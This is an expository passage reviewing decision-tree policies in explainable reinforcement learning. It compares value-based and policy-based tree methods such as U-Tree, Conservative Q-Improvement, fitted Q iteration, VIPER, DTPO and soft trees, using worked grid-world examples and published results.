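# Decision-tree policies in explainable reinforcement learning: policy-based and value-based approaches

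## How a decision tree chooses actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most of its well-known results, in games and robotics, come from agents that choose their actions with a deep neural network. Such a network may have millions of numerical weights, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the agent chose one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning works on this problem. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the interest in it to a project on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers.

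A decision-tree policy chooses an action by running a short series of tests on readable features of the situation, such as the angle of a pole or the speed of a cart. It doesn't use a neural network when it acts. This is useful in practice because, as Ringer and Tokic (2026) point out in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a neural-network policy is typically not an option where a system needs verification and someone has to answer for its behaviour.

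Some trees, usually called value-based, store an estimate of the reward each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate. Others, usually called policy-based, store only the action, and their designers tune them directly for the reward they collect. Both names come from reinforcement learning in general, where they already had their own meanings.

### States, rewards and values

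The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the rewards or the transitions and has to learn about them by acting.

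A policy, π for short, is the agent's rule for acting: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with a discount on later ones. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, define the goal in the usual way, as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

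J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (a number between 0 and 1), and E is the average over everything random, including the starting state. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The state value Vπ(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The action value, or Q-value, Qπ(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s, whatever π recommends there, and follows π from then on. If s′ is the next state, then

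Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Vπ(s′) ]

Under the best possible policy the agent's next action will always be the one with the highest value, so the optimal action values, which carry a star, satisfy

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The Bellman equation replaces an infinite sum with a relation between one step and the next, and the optimal values are its only solution (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent that has Q⋆ can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action, called the greedy action, in every state. State values alone are not enough, because choosing an action from them also requires knowing where each action leads.

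Learning algorithms differ in which of these objects they learn. Q-learning, the standard value-based method, keeps an estimate of each action value. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Policy-based methods adjust the policy itself. Policy gradient methods, the main family, run the current policy and make actions that did better than expected more likely. Many of them also learn a value function to estimate what to expect. These are called actor-critic methods, in which the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. Murphy still classifies them as policy-based, so a policy-based method can use a value function even when no tree is involved.

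### The parts of a tree

A decision tree starts at a single node, the root. Every internal node tests the state, usually by comparing one feature with one threshold, such as "x ≤ 1". Such a test is called an axis-aligned split because it cuts the state space parallel to an axis. Two branches leave the node, one for true and one for false, and each leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. Each state therefore follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path. A tree of depth D has at most 2ᴰ leaves, so a tree with one test can separate the states into only two groups and select at most two different actions.

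Some trees loosen these rules. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. A soft tree sends a state down all its branches at once with different weights, where an ordinary or crisp tree sends it down exactly one. The smallest case, with one test and two leaves, shows the difference. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form:

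f(s, a) = μ(s) · y₁(a) + (1 − μ(s)) · y₂(a)

The number μ(s) is the outcome of the test, and y₁(a) and y₂(a) are the numbers the two leaves hold for action a. In a crisp tree, μ(s) is either 1 or 0, so only one leaf affects the output. In a soft tree, μ(s) can be a value such as 0.8, and the output is a blend of both leaves. A soft tree can be trained with the gradient methods used for neural networks, because a small shift in the threshold changes the output only a little. However, a reader can't follow a single path through a soft tree to its output.

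### Four cells and one test

Kohler and colleagues use a square world of four cells, small enough to solve by hand. Each state has two features, the x and y coordinates of the agent's cell, which are each either 0.5 or 1.5. The agent can move right, down, left or up, and stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. The bottom-right cell is the goal. Once there, the agent stays forever, and every action earns a reward of 1. Actions taken in the other three cells earn 0. The agent starts in any of the four cells with equal probability.

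An optimal policy takes the shortest route to the goal, and a tree with a single test achieves this: if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down. In the top-left cell, x is 0.5, so the agent goes right. Now x is 1.5, so it goes down and reaches the goal. From each of the other two non-goal cells, it reaches the goal in one step. In the goal cell, the tree still chooses down, which moves the agent against the wall. This doesn't lower its reward, because all actions there earn the same.

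With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. An agent that starts one step from the goal receives this one step later, for a return of 99, and an agent that starts two steps away gets 98.01. The average over the four starting cells is about 99, and no policy does better. A single leaf that always goes right reaches the goal only from the bottom row and averages 49.75. Adding one test therefore roughly doubles the return, and a second test could add nothing. The world makes a good benchmark because the best small tree is known in advance. The algorithms that Kohler and colleagues used to learn the tree directly from reward seldom found it.

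The Bellman equation also yields the optimal action values for each cell:

| Cell | x, y | Right | Down | Left | Up | The tree's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5, 1.5 | 98.01 | 98.01 | 97.03 | 97.03 | right |
| Top right | 1.5, 1.5 | 98.01 | 99.00 | 97.03 | 98.01 | down |
| Bottom left | 0.5, 0.5 | 99.00 | 98.01 | 98.01 | 97.03 | right |
| Bottom right (goal) | 1.5, 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | down |

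In every row, the tree's action has the highest value or ties for the highest. The ties make such a small tree possible. In the top-left cell, right and down are equally good, so the tree can give that cell the same action as the cell below it.

The same test can be used with leaves that each hold four values, one per action, instead of a single action. If each leaf stores the plain average over its two cells, the leaf for x ≤ 1 holds about 98.5 for right, 98.0 for down, 97.5 for left and 97.0 for up. The leaf for x > 1 holds 99.5 for down, 99.0 for right and for up, and 98.5 for left. An agent that takes the action with the highest value in its leaf behaves exactly like the first tree. The stored 98.5 for going right is wrong in both cells it covers, where the true values are 99.00 and 98.01, but the actions are still in the right order, and the agent's choice depends only on that order.

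### What a leaf holds and what training optimises

A leaf of a decision tree can hold either an action or a value for each action. People often mean this difference when they call a tree policy-based or value-based. Silva and colleagues set up their soft trees in both ways, using tests of the same form but putting either action probabilities or Q-values in the leaves.

"Value-based" and "policy-based" can also refer to what training optimises. This can be the return itself, the accuracy of the values, as in Q-learning, or agreement with a teacher, an already trained model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour the tree is meant to copy. A tree trained to copy a teacher is called a distilled tree. In reinforcement learning generally, the two terms describe the learning method, which is closer to this second sense. The two senses often coincide. For example, a tree built with *Conservative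 Q-Improvement* (2019), a method by Roth and colleagues, is value-based in both senses. Each leaf stores one Q-value per available action, the Q-learning rule updates these values, and the agent takes the action with the largest value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.

Other methods use action values to train the tree but do not store them in it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that produces a tree whose leaves contain only actions. VIPER trains the tree to imitate a neural network, the teacher. The teacher selects an action in each of many states, and a standard tree-growing program fits a tree to those examples. VIPER samples the examples in proportion to the gap between the state's value under the teacher and the value of the worst action there, so the tree is trained more on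 states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward. In the grid world, this gap would be about 1.97 for the two cells next to the goal, 0.98 for the top-left cell and zero for the goal, where no action can be a mistake.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO, an algorithm that trains a tree without a teacher. DTPO starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeatedly refits the tree so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. It aims to maximize return, and at the end of training it sets each leaf to always choose its most probable action. DTPO also trains a neural network to estimate state values, which it uses to judge whether results are better than expected. The network is opaque, but the policy is still readable because the tree chooses actions without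 it.

A tree can also copy values. Saulières describes the Linear Model U-trees of Liu and colleagues, which approximate a trained network's Q-values with a linear formula in each leaf. In some experiments by Kohler and colleagues, Q-learning estimates values for both tests and moves, but the tree they extract afterwards records only the tests and moves with the highest values.

| Method | What a leaf holds | What training optimises | Where values come in |
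|---|---|---|---|
| *Conservative Q-Improvement* | a value for each action | accuracy of values | in the leaves |
| Linear Model U-trees, in Saulières | a formula for action values | agreement with a teacher's values | in the leaves |
| VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues | an action | agreement with a teacher's actions | as weights on the training examples |
| DTPO, by Vos and Verwer | action probabilities, rounded to one action | return | in a neural estimator, unused once training ends |
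| Q-learning over tests and moves, by Kohler and colleagues | an action | accuracy of values | in the learner, absent from the tree |

It is clearest to call a tree value-based if its leaves hold action values, and policy-based if it holds actions or action probabilities and is trained directly to maximize return. DTPO's tree is then policy-based and VIPER's is distilled, although a reader could not tell which was which from the finished trees alone. The distinction matters for weighing evidence because a failure of Q-learning to find good tests would count against that training method without settling whether action values are worth having in a leaf.

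### Readable trees and two kinds of explanation

The usual argument for trees is that a person can do by hand what the tree does. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Claire Glanois and colleagues call a model simulatable if a human can work through its computation, and decomposable if each of its parts makes intuitive sense. According to *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising tree policies, a tree with a limited number of leaves meets both conditions because a person can follow the decision path manually and each test along it is an understandable rule.

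A decision tree is not always simulatable or decomposable. Glanois and colleagues note that a very deep tree may not be simulatable, while a neural network with only a few hidden units may be. Even a small tree is not decomposable if it is built on complicated engineered features, because a threshold on a quantity nobody understands explains little. Ringer and Tokic likewise ask that a policy be compact enough to read and simulate, as well as explicit in form.

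How small a tree needs to be depends on its purpose. To keep their trees interpretable, Vos and Verwer allow at most 16 leaves, which in a balanced tree means four comparisons per decision. Bastani and colleagues call trees of under 1,000 nodes relatively small, but they wanted trees that a computer could verify. A balanced tree of that size needs only about nine comparisons per decision, so a single decision can be easy to trace even when the whole policy is too large for a person to keep in mind. Whether people understand trees better than the alternatives has to be tested in user studies.

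Explanations of an agent can also be divided into intrinsic and post-hoc. An explanation is intrinsic when the model that chooses the actions is itself readable. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards by applying a separate method to a model that is not readable. A common example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network's choice. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, describes this division as commonly used and classifies decision trees as intrinsic.

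Whether a distilled tree is an intrinsic or a post-hoc explanation depends on how it is used after training. If the tree replaces the network it was trained to imitate, it is an intrinsic explanation of the new agent. If the network keeps acting and the tree only illustrates it, the explanation is post-hoc, and Milani and colleagues warn that it still explains the approximation, not the original policy. Suppose a network in the grid world always goes left in the goal cell, which is as good as any other action there, while the one-test tree goes down. The tree could replace the network perfectly, since it collects the same return from every starting cell, but it misdescribes what the network does in one of the four cells.

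## The case for storing action values in the leaves

The first argument for value-based trees is that Q-learning can update them from a single step of experience (the state, the action, the reward and the next state). The agent can therefore correct the values in a leaf after every move while it continues to act with the same tree. The update also works regardless of why the agent chose the action, because the target uses the best estimated value in the next state, whether or not the agent then takes the best action there. A value-based learner can thus use random moves, moves made under an earlier policy, or logs of another controller running the same system.

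The values also show where the tree is too coarse. If the same action leads to very different outcomes in different parts of a leaf, a single value can't describe them all, and a new test is worth considering. The tree starts as a single leaf and gains tests only in regions where the outcomes differ this way, so the designer doesn't have to choose its shape in advance.

The finished tree also records the estimated value of each alternative action. In the four-cell world, the leaf for x ≤ 1 shows that the agent goes right and that going down would have been only slightly worse. A leaf that stores only the action "right" leaves out the second fact.

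### Tests where the values differ

Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents that perceive the world as a list of bits, or yes-or-no features. Their G algorithm first treats the whole world as one state and learns one set of action values for it, while gathering statistics on each bit. If the action values differ significantly depending on whether a bit is on or off, the algorithm splits the tree on that bit and repeats the process in each new leaf.

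This works well when most features are irrelevant. With 100 bits, a full table of values would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows. If only three of the bits matter, a tree with eight leaves is enough, and the algorithm never has to build the table. Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network. In one domain, G reliably found the optimal policy, while backpropagation failed in every run despite many combinations of parameters. The result is weak evidence about current networks because it used those of 1991, but it showed that a tree could learn values from delayed reward.

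Testing one bit at a time can miss bits that matter only in combination. Suppose an action is rewarded only when exactly one of two switches is on. The first switch makes no difference to the reward when averaged over the second, and vice versa, so neither bit passes the test even though the two together determine the reward.

U-Tree can find such combinations. McCallum (1996) applied it to a driving task in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm stores every transition the agent experiences in the leaf where it belongs. Below each leaf it grows provisional nodes, called the fringe, and divides the leaf's transitions among them. It then compares the discounted future rewards in the fringe nodes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. If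 chance would rarely produce such a gap, the fringe nodes become real leaves and keep their transitions, so they start with data. A fringe two or more levels deep can reveal features that matter only jointly, such as the two switches.

U-Tree can also test what the agent observed or did one or more steps earlier. McCallum needed this because the driving agent sees very little at once. It weaves through traffic on a four-lane highway, looks along one lane at a time, and has to remember what it saw in the others. It loses 10 points whenever it scrapes past a slower truck and 1 point whenever a fast truck is honking behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1.

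The simulated highway has more than 21,000 states, and the agent's sensors can deliver more than 2,500 different readings. Some situations require the agent to remember three steps, and a table of every three-reading sequence would need over 15 billion rows. U-Tree's solution used 143 leaves and drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand. Uther and Veloso extended the method to continuous features in 1998.

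A tree with 143 leaves is small for that task, but it is still a lot to read, with about nine times as many leaves as Vos and Verwer allow. McCallum wanted a compact set of internal states for learning, not a readable tree, so the splitting test accepts any distinction that helps to predict reward. For example, driving with a truck close behind may be worth less than driving on an open road, even where the right action is the same. U-Tree would separate the two situations, which would make the tree larger without changing what the agent does.

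### Tests on the history of a leaf

Larry Pyeatt and Adele Howe (2001) instead used changes in a leaf's values during learning to decide when to split it. As Roth and colleagues describe the later version of the method, each leaf keeps a history of the changes that Q-learning makes to its values, and the algorithm splits the leaf when they appear to come from two distributions.

Suppose a leaf covers two equally common kinds of state, and an action is worth 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The estimate will hover around 15. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to the first kind lowers the estimate by about 0.5, and each visit to the second raises it by about the same amount. The changes form two clumps, whereas in a leaf where all states have similar values they would form one clump around zero. The method can detect this difference without having to store whole transitions and compare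 their futures, which U-Tree does.

However, values also change because the agent is improving. A leaf's estimate may rise for thousands of steps as the leaves the agent reaches later improve, and a history that spans this period can look like a mixture of different states even if the states in the leaf are all alike. A longer history reduces this risk somewhat, but it also slows the tree's growth.

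This matters more because none of these methods can undo a test once they have added it. The first test goes at the root, so every later state passes through it. The algorithm chooses this test when its value estimates are at their worst, using experience gathered under a poor policy. Silva and colleagues object that such greedy methods improve the tree one piece at a time and never adjust the whole model to a common objective. They add that trees trained this way had not matched the success of deep learning.

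### Rebuilding the tree from stored experience

Fitted Q iteration avoids permanent tests by building a new tree in every round. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a fixed set of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. In the first round they fit a model that predicts the immediate reward from the state and the action. In round N they give every transition a new target,

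target = r + γ max over a′ of Q_N₋₁(s′, a′)

and fit a new model to these targets. Each round extends the horizon by one step. The second model estimates the best return over two steps, the third over three, and so on. The whole problem becomes a sequence of ordinary prediction tasks, and any regression method can serve, including a tree.

Ernst and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the tests. CART, the classical method, considers the possible features and thresholds at each node and picks the test that most reduces the variance of the targets within the resulting groups. It then uses cross-validation to select which branches to prune. Extra-Trees, which they developed, draws a few tests at random, keeps the best-scoring one, and averages the predictions of 50 trees grown this way. Other variants choose tests without using the targets, for instance by always splitting at the median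 of a feature.

They made no assumption about how the transitions had been collected, and their experiments show that trees can learn a good policy from another policy's experience. In the "Car on the Hill" problem, a car has to reach a hilltop without moving too fast or rolling too far back. The data came from 1,000 episodes of random driving, which produced 58,090 transitions and only 18 successful arrivals. An ensemble of trees trained on this data produced a policy that drove optimally from the bottom of the hill. Its average return over a grid of starting states was about 0.30, compared with a best possible return of 0.36.

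An agent can in principle learn from data gathered by other policies, but the data still have to contain the relevant events. In another task, a two-link pendulum called the Acrobot has to swing itself upright, and random actions achieved this in only 21 of 2,000 episodes. Extra-Trees scored 0.0107 with the random data and 0.0447 with data from an agent that mostly followed its current value estimates while it gathered more experience.

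The results are much less encouraging for anyone who wants to read the policy. In this table, the score is the average return from a set of starting states, and the single trees are pruned CART trees.

| Task and data | Single tree | Extra-Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Car on the Hill, 1,000 episodes | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Car on the Hill, 100 episodes | −0.26 | 0.12 |
| Acrobot, data from a mostly greedy agent | 0.0006 | 0.0447 |
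| Balancing a bicycle, 1,000 episodes | −0.027 | 0 |

In the bicycle task, a score of 0 means the rider never fell. With Extra-Trees, the bicycle stayed up for 500 simulated seconds in all 90 test rides. Single trees never kept it up that long, even with the largest data set. The main advantage of a tree is that a reader can follow a single path through it, and the models with the best results in Ernst and colleagues lose that advantage because they average over 50 trees.

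Silva and colleagues also criticise relearning the tree from scratch as inefficient and not guaranteed to converge. Convergence is indeed not guaranteed for CART, whose tests can change from round to round, but Ernst and colleagues prove convergence for trees whose tests stay the same while only the values in the leaves change. Even when the tests change, the estimates stay bounded because each leaf predicts an average of its targets. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ is 0.98, no estimate can exceed 50. Some other regression methods did diverge in Ernst and colleagues' experiments.

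A more practical limit is that fitted Q iteration must construct or update an ensemble in every iteration, which, according to *Tree-Based On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, confines it to batches of stored data. The method removes the problem of permanent tests but loses the ability to learn after each step, which was one of the attractions of action values.

The simplest of the 2005 experiments also shows why accurate values can need a large tree. A point moves along a line from 0 to 10. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 100 and leaving on the left gives 50, but γ = 0.75 discounts distant rewards so quickly that the smaller reward is the better choice near the left end. The policy that Ernst and colleagues obtained from a CART model goes left below 2.7 and right otherwise, which a tree can express with one test. However, the value of each action varies along the whole line, and a tree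 can only approximate it with a series of constant steps. Each extra step makes the values more accurate, but nearly all of them leave the policy unchanged.

In their results with 2,010 transitions, the CART model had an average squared Bellman error of 1.96, against 0.60 for Extra-Trees, but the returns of the two policies differed by no more than one percent. Das Gupta (2015) makes the general point that methods representing a policy directly often need fewer parameters than methods that predict value.

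### Adding a test only when the policy improves

*Conservative Q-Improvement* keeps the action values but uses a different splitting rule, adding a test only if it is expected to increase the reward the agent collects. The rule is meant to limit the tree's size, because Roth and colleagues assume that smaller trees are easier to understand. They cite an early chess program whose decision tree explained the program fully but was so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding it.

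The tree starts as one leaf. Each leaf stores its action values and a list of candidate tests, with several thresholds for each feature. For every candidate, the algorithm also keeps action values and visit frequencies for the two children that the split would create. When the agent passes through a leaf, the algorithm updates the leaf's action values and, for each candidate, the values of the child that the state would fall into. It can then estimate what a split would achieve before making it.

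The estimated gain from a candidate is

gain = V × [ v₁ (max over a of Q₁(a) − Q(aₜ)) + v₂ (max over a of Q₂(a) − Q(aₜ)) ]

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the values in the two hypothetical children, and Q(aₜ) is the existing leaf's value for the action just taken. The weights v₁ and v₂ are the shares of the leaf's visits that would go to each child. The algorithm computes V, the share of all steps that end in this leaf, by multiplying the visit frequencies along the path from the root. A large improvement in a leaf that the agent almost never reaches therefore counts for little.

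Suppose the agent spends 40% of its steps in a leaf whose best action has the value 10, and a candidate test divides those visits equally. If the same action is best on both sides, worth 14 on one and 6 on the other, the gain is 0.4 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4) = 0. U-Tree would probably make this split, because the values differ so much. If instead the old action is worth 10 on both sides, but another action is worth 12 on the left, the gain is 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0) = 0.4. Once the estimates have settled, a test has a positive gain only if the best action differs between the two sides.

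On exploratory steps, the published formula can overestimate the gain from a split. It compares the children with the action the agent has just taken, which was chosen at random and may be a poor one. The computed gain then includes the difference between that action and the best one in the existing leaf, an improvement the agent could have made without a split.

The algorithm splits a leaf only when a candidate test's gain exceeds a threshold, which starts high and shrinks slightly at every step without a split. In the experiments the algorithm multiplied the threshold by 0.9999 each time, so it halved about every 7,000 steps. The first candidate to exceed the threshold becomes a real test, its hypothetical children become leaves, and the threshold returns to its starting value. The wait gives the new leaves time to learn sensible values before the next split. It also tends to favour the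 most useful test, because a larger gain meets the threshold sooner.

### The RobotNav comparison

Roth and colleagues tested the algorithm in RobotNav, a two-dimensional world where a robot must reach a goal and avoid obstacles. They compared it with Pyeatt's 2003 version of the history method, the best earlier learner of this kind they knew of. They searched for good settings for both algorithms, tuning their own once for reward and once for a small tree. They ran ten trials per configuration, each with 500,000 training steps and 50,000 evaluation steps.

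| Method | Average number of nodes | Average reward per episode | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | −75.73 | 59.05 |
| *Conservative Q-Improvement*, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.59 | 0.45 |
| *Conservative Q-Improvement*, tuned for size | 7 | −27.20 | 26.50 |

A seven-node tree has three tests and four leaves, so it is easy to read. Trees of this size scored better on average than trees more than 25 times as large. They averaged lower than the 20-node trees because of a single failed trial. The other nine trials averaged −18.825, so the failed one must have scored about −102.6. Pyeatt's best trial scored −19.58, so the older method could find a good policy, but not reliably.

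Roth and colleagues also forced Pyeatt's method to build small trees by requiring 50,000 entries in a leaf's history before the leaf could split. The trees shrank to 19 and 21 nodes, and the average reward fell to about −102.6, the same level as the failed trial. In trees of equal size, tests chosen for reward were far more useful than tests chosen from the history of values.

The tree sizes call for some caution because they seem to depend on the length of the run. Pyeatt's method did best with a minimum history of 5,000 entries. If each new leaf starts with an empty history, 500,000 steps allow at most 100 splits, or 201 nodes, and the trees averaged 194 nodes. With a minimum of 50,000, the limit is ten splits, or 21 nodes. The method seems to have split almost every time its settings allowed, so a longer run would have produced larger trees. This supports the criticism that in a continuous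 world there is always some difference in value left to find.

The new algorithm's smallest trees also depend on the length of training. Their threshold for splitting started at 10⁷ and took about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. If gains are about 1, a run of 500,000 steps therefore allows three splits, the number in a seven-node tree. When Roth and colleagues raised the starting threshold beyond 10⁸, the reward dropped below −100 because training ended before the tree had made enough splits. They recommend longer training to get small trees without this loss. A user still has to choose a starting threshold that suits the task and the length of the run.

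The comparison covers one simple environment and one earlier method. Roth and colleagues mention similar behaviour in preliminary experiments elsewhere but give no figures. They also describe their algorithm as "strictly additive", meaning it can't remove or replace a test, even if an early one turns out badly. They name rebalancing the tree during learning as future work.

### Evolving the tests and learning the values

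In *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, Custode and Iacca deal with permanent tests by using an evolutionary algorithm to search for the tests and Q-learning to find which action belongs in each leaf. They argue that existing methods for optimising trees in reinforcement learning usually either choose tests greedily or ignore the rewards from the environment, and so easily get stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the tree although a better one exists.

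The outer search uses grammatical evolution, in which each candidate is a string of numbers that a fixed grammar translates into a tree of tests. The inner search uses Q-learning to set the action values in the leaves. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, a 2025 application of the method, each leaf of a new tree starts with a random value between −1 and 1 for every action. The agent then acts in the environment, and after each step the Q-learning rule updates the leaf the agent used. The evolutionary algorithm keeps strong trees and varies them to produce the next generation, which can change any test, including the one at the root.

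This removes the most serious objection to growing a tree one test at a time. The action values can also be less accurate, because evolution selects whole trees by how well they perform, and a tree with crude values survives as long as the best action in each leaf has the highest value. The leaves are value-based, while evolution chooses the tests to increase return. This approach needs more experience than *Conservative Q-Improvement*, which grows one tree in one run, because every candidate tree needs its own episodes to estimate the values in its leaves, and most candidates are discarded.

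Custode and Iacca tested the method on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a mountain, and landing a spacecraft. They report results competitive with the state of the art in performance and interpretability. Small trees are most likely to do well on tasks like these, which have a handful of readable features and a few discrete actions.

Continuous actions are harder for any tree of this kind, because a leaf can't list a value for each of infinitely many actions. Ernst and colleagues addressed this with trees that can test the action as well as the state. Each tree divides the actions into finitely many ranges, so the agent only has to compare one value per range. Custode and Iacca later took another approach, which *BASIL* (2025), a paper on evolving compact rules for acting, summarises as a cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm with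 evolved binary trees.

Researchers were still developing trees with Q-learning leaves in 2025, as the supply-chain work shows. Others have adapted the older U-Tree design to copy neural networks. The Linear Model U-trees that Saulières reviews extend its continuous version. Researchers train trees to copy a network partly because of how U-Tree and its descendants learn. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) observe in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that these methods depend on statistics stored in the leaves, so a designer can't replace their value estimates with a neural network during training. The tree therefore has to learn the task with the same few leaves that make it readable.

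## The case for optimising the tree as a policy

When a tree stores only actions, the value estimates can come from a larger model, such as a neural network that the designer discards after training. The tree's few leaves then only have to hold the right actions.

The main argument for this approach is that the agent acts with the finished tree, so training should maximise that tree's return. A tree with 16 leaves will make errors in most tasks. If it is trained to predict values or copy a teacher, those errors may fall in states where they lose a lot of reward. Training it for return pushes the errors towards states where they lose the least. Vos and Verwer add that Q-learning usually departs from the current policy to learn values for the whole state space, whereas policy gradient methods improve the policy only in the states it reaches. The narrower focus of policy gradients suits a small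 tree, which has too few leaves to use any on states the agent never reaches.

Return is hard to optimise, however, because the worth of one leaf's action depends on the other leaves. In the one-test tree for the four-cell world, changing the action for x ≤ 1 from down to right raises the average return by 24.75 if the other leaf goes right, but by about 49.25 if the other leaf goes down. *SPOT* makes the general point that a designer can't simply optimise the tree on a fixed set of state-action examples, because its return depends on the dynamics of the whole problem. Finding the best tree is generally NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

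### Why a hard test has no useful gradient

A training program improves a neural network in small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the objective changes as each weight increases, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective.

The gradient of the return with respect to the threshold in "x ≤ 1" is zero, because raising the threshold to 1.1 moves no cell to the other side and leaves the return unchanged. At a threshold of 2, all four cells fall on one side and the tree does no better than a single leaf, but the gradient is zero there too, so gradient-based training would not lower the threshold. The return changes only in jumps, when the threshold passes 0.5 or 1.5. With continuous features, the average return can change smoothly, because states near the threshold switch sides a few at a time. But the usual training formula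 computes a gradient at each visited state separately, and those gradients are still zero. The choice of feature can't be adjusted gradually either, since a hard test on one feature must use either x or y.

The leaves don't have this problem. If a leaf holds action probabilities, a small change in them produces a small change in behaviour, and the policy gradient applies:

∇J(π) = E[ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ],  with  Âₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

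Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and Âₜ is the estimated advantage, or how much better the step turned out than expected.

The critic V estimates state values. Suppose that early in training its estimates are 60 for the top-right cell and 100 for the goal. Moving down from the top-right cell then has an advantage of 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 60 = 39, so training makes that move more likely. Running into the wall instead has an advantage of 0.99 × 60 − 60 = −0.6, so training makes it less likely. In the goal cell, every action has an advantage of 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, so training does not favour any of them.

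Most of the methods below use a version of this called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It caps the gain an update can get from changing an action's probability, usually once the change reaches about 20%.

Policy Tree (Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling, 2015) was an early attempt to build a tree using policy gradients. According to Vos and Verwer, it trains linear models in the leaves and adds tests greedily. It trains well, but a reader has to interpret a different formula in every leaf, and the algorithm can't remove a test once it has added it. Likmeta and colleagues (2020) instead had experts write the tests and trained only the values in the leaves.

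### Soft trees made crisp afterwards

A soft tree makes the tests themselves trainable. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, give the usual form of a soft test:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

The test multiplies each feature in x by a weight in w, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold b. The S-shaped curve turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, the share of the state that goes down the "true" branch. The steepness α sets how abruptly the curve goes from 0 to 1.

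To get a readable tree, the designer then makes it crisp. Each test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, and its steepness goes to infinity, so the answer becomes yes or no. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. Each of these steps can change what the agent does. For example, if a test has weights of 2 and 1, a threshold of 1, and feature values of 0.3 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.6, so most of the probability goes to the "true" branch. Without the second feature, the sum is 0.6, and all of the probability goes to the "false" branch.

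Conversion can severely reduce a tree's performance. In Lunar Lander, where a craft has to land on a pad by firing its engines, Paleja and colleagues trained an eight-leaf soft tree that scored 226.4 on average before conversion and −451.6 after. In a pole-balancing task, the return fell from a perfect 1,000 to 5. The tree a reader would inspect was therefore a different and much worse policy than the trained one.

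A designer can reduce the loss by training the soft tree to resemble a crisp one. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, adds a penalty that pushes each test towards relying on one feature. The concentration measure is 0 when all features have equal weight and 1 when a single feature has all of it. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, average concentration rose from 0.13 to 0.72 during training, and the agent still succeeded in every final evaluation episode. By Yang's formula, a test at 0.13 effectively uses about 2.9 of the four features, and a test at 0.72 about 1.3. Yang ran only two random seeds per task. The tree also stays soft, so a reader can't follow a single path through it.

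### Gradients through the hard step

Paleja and colleagues instead kept the tree crisp throughout training. Their interpretable continuous control trees use the straight-through trick. When the agent acts, each test looks at one feature and gives a yes or no. When the training program calculates the gradient, it treats the hard step as if it were smooth.

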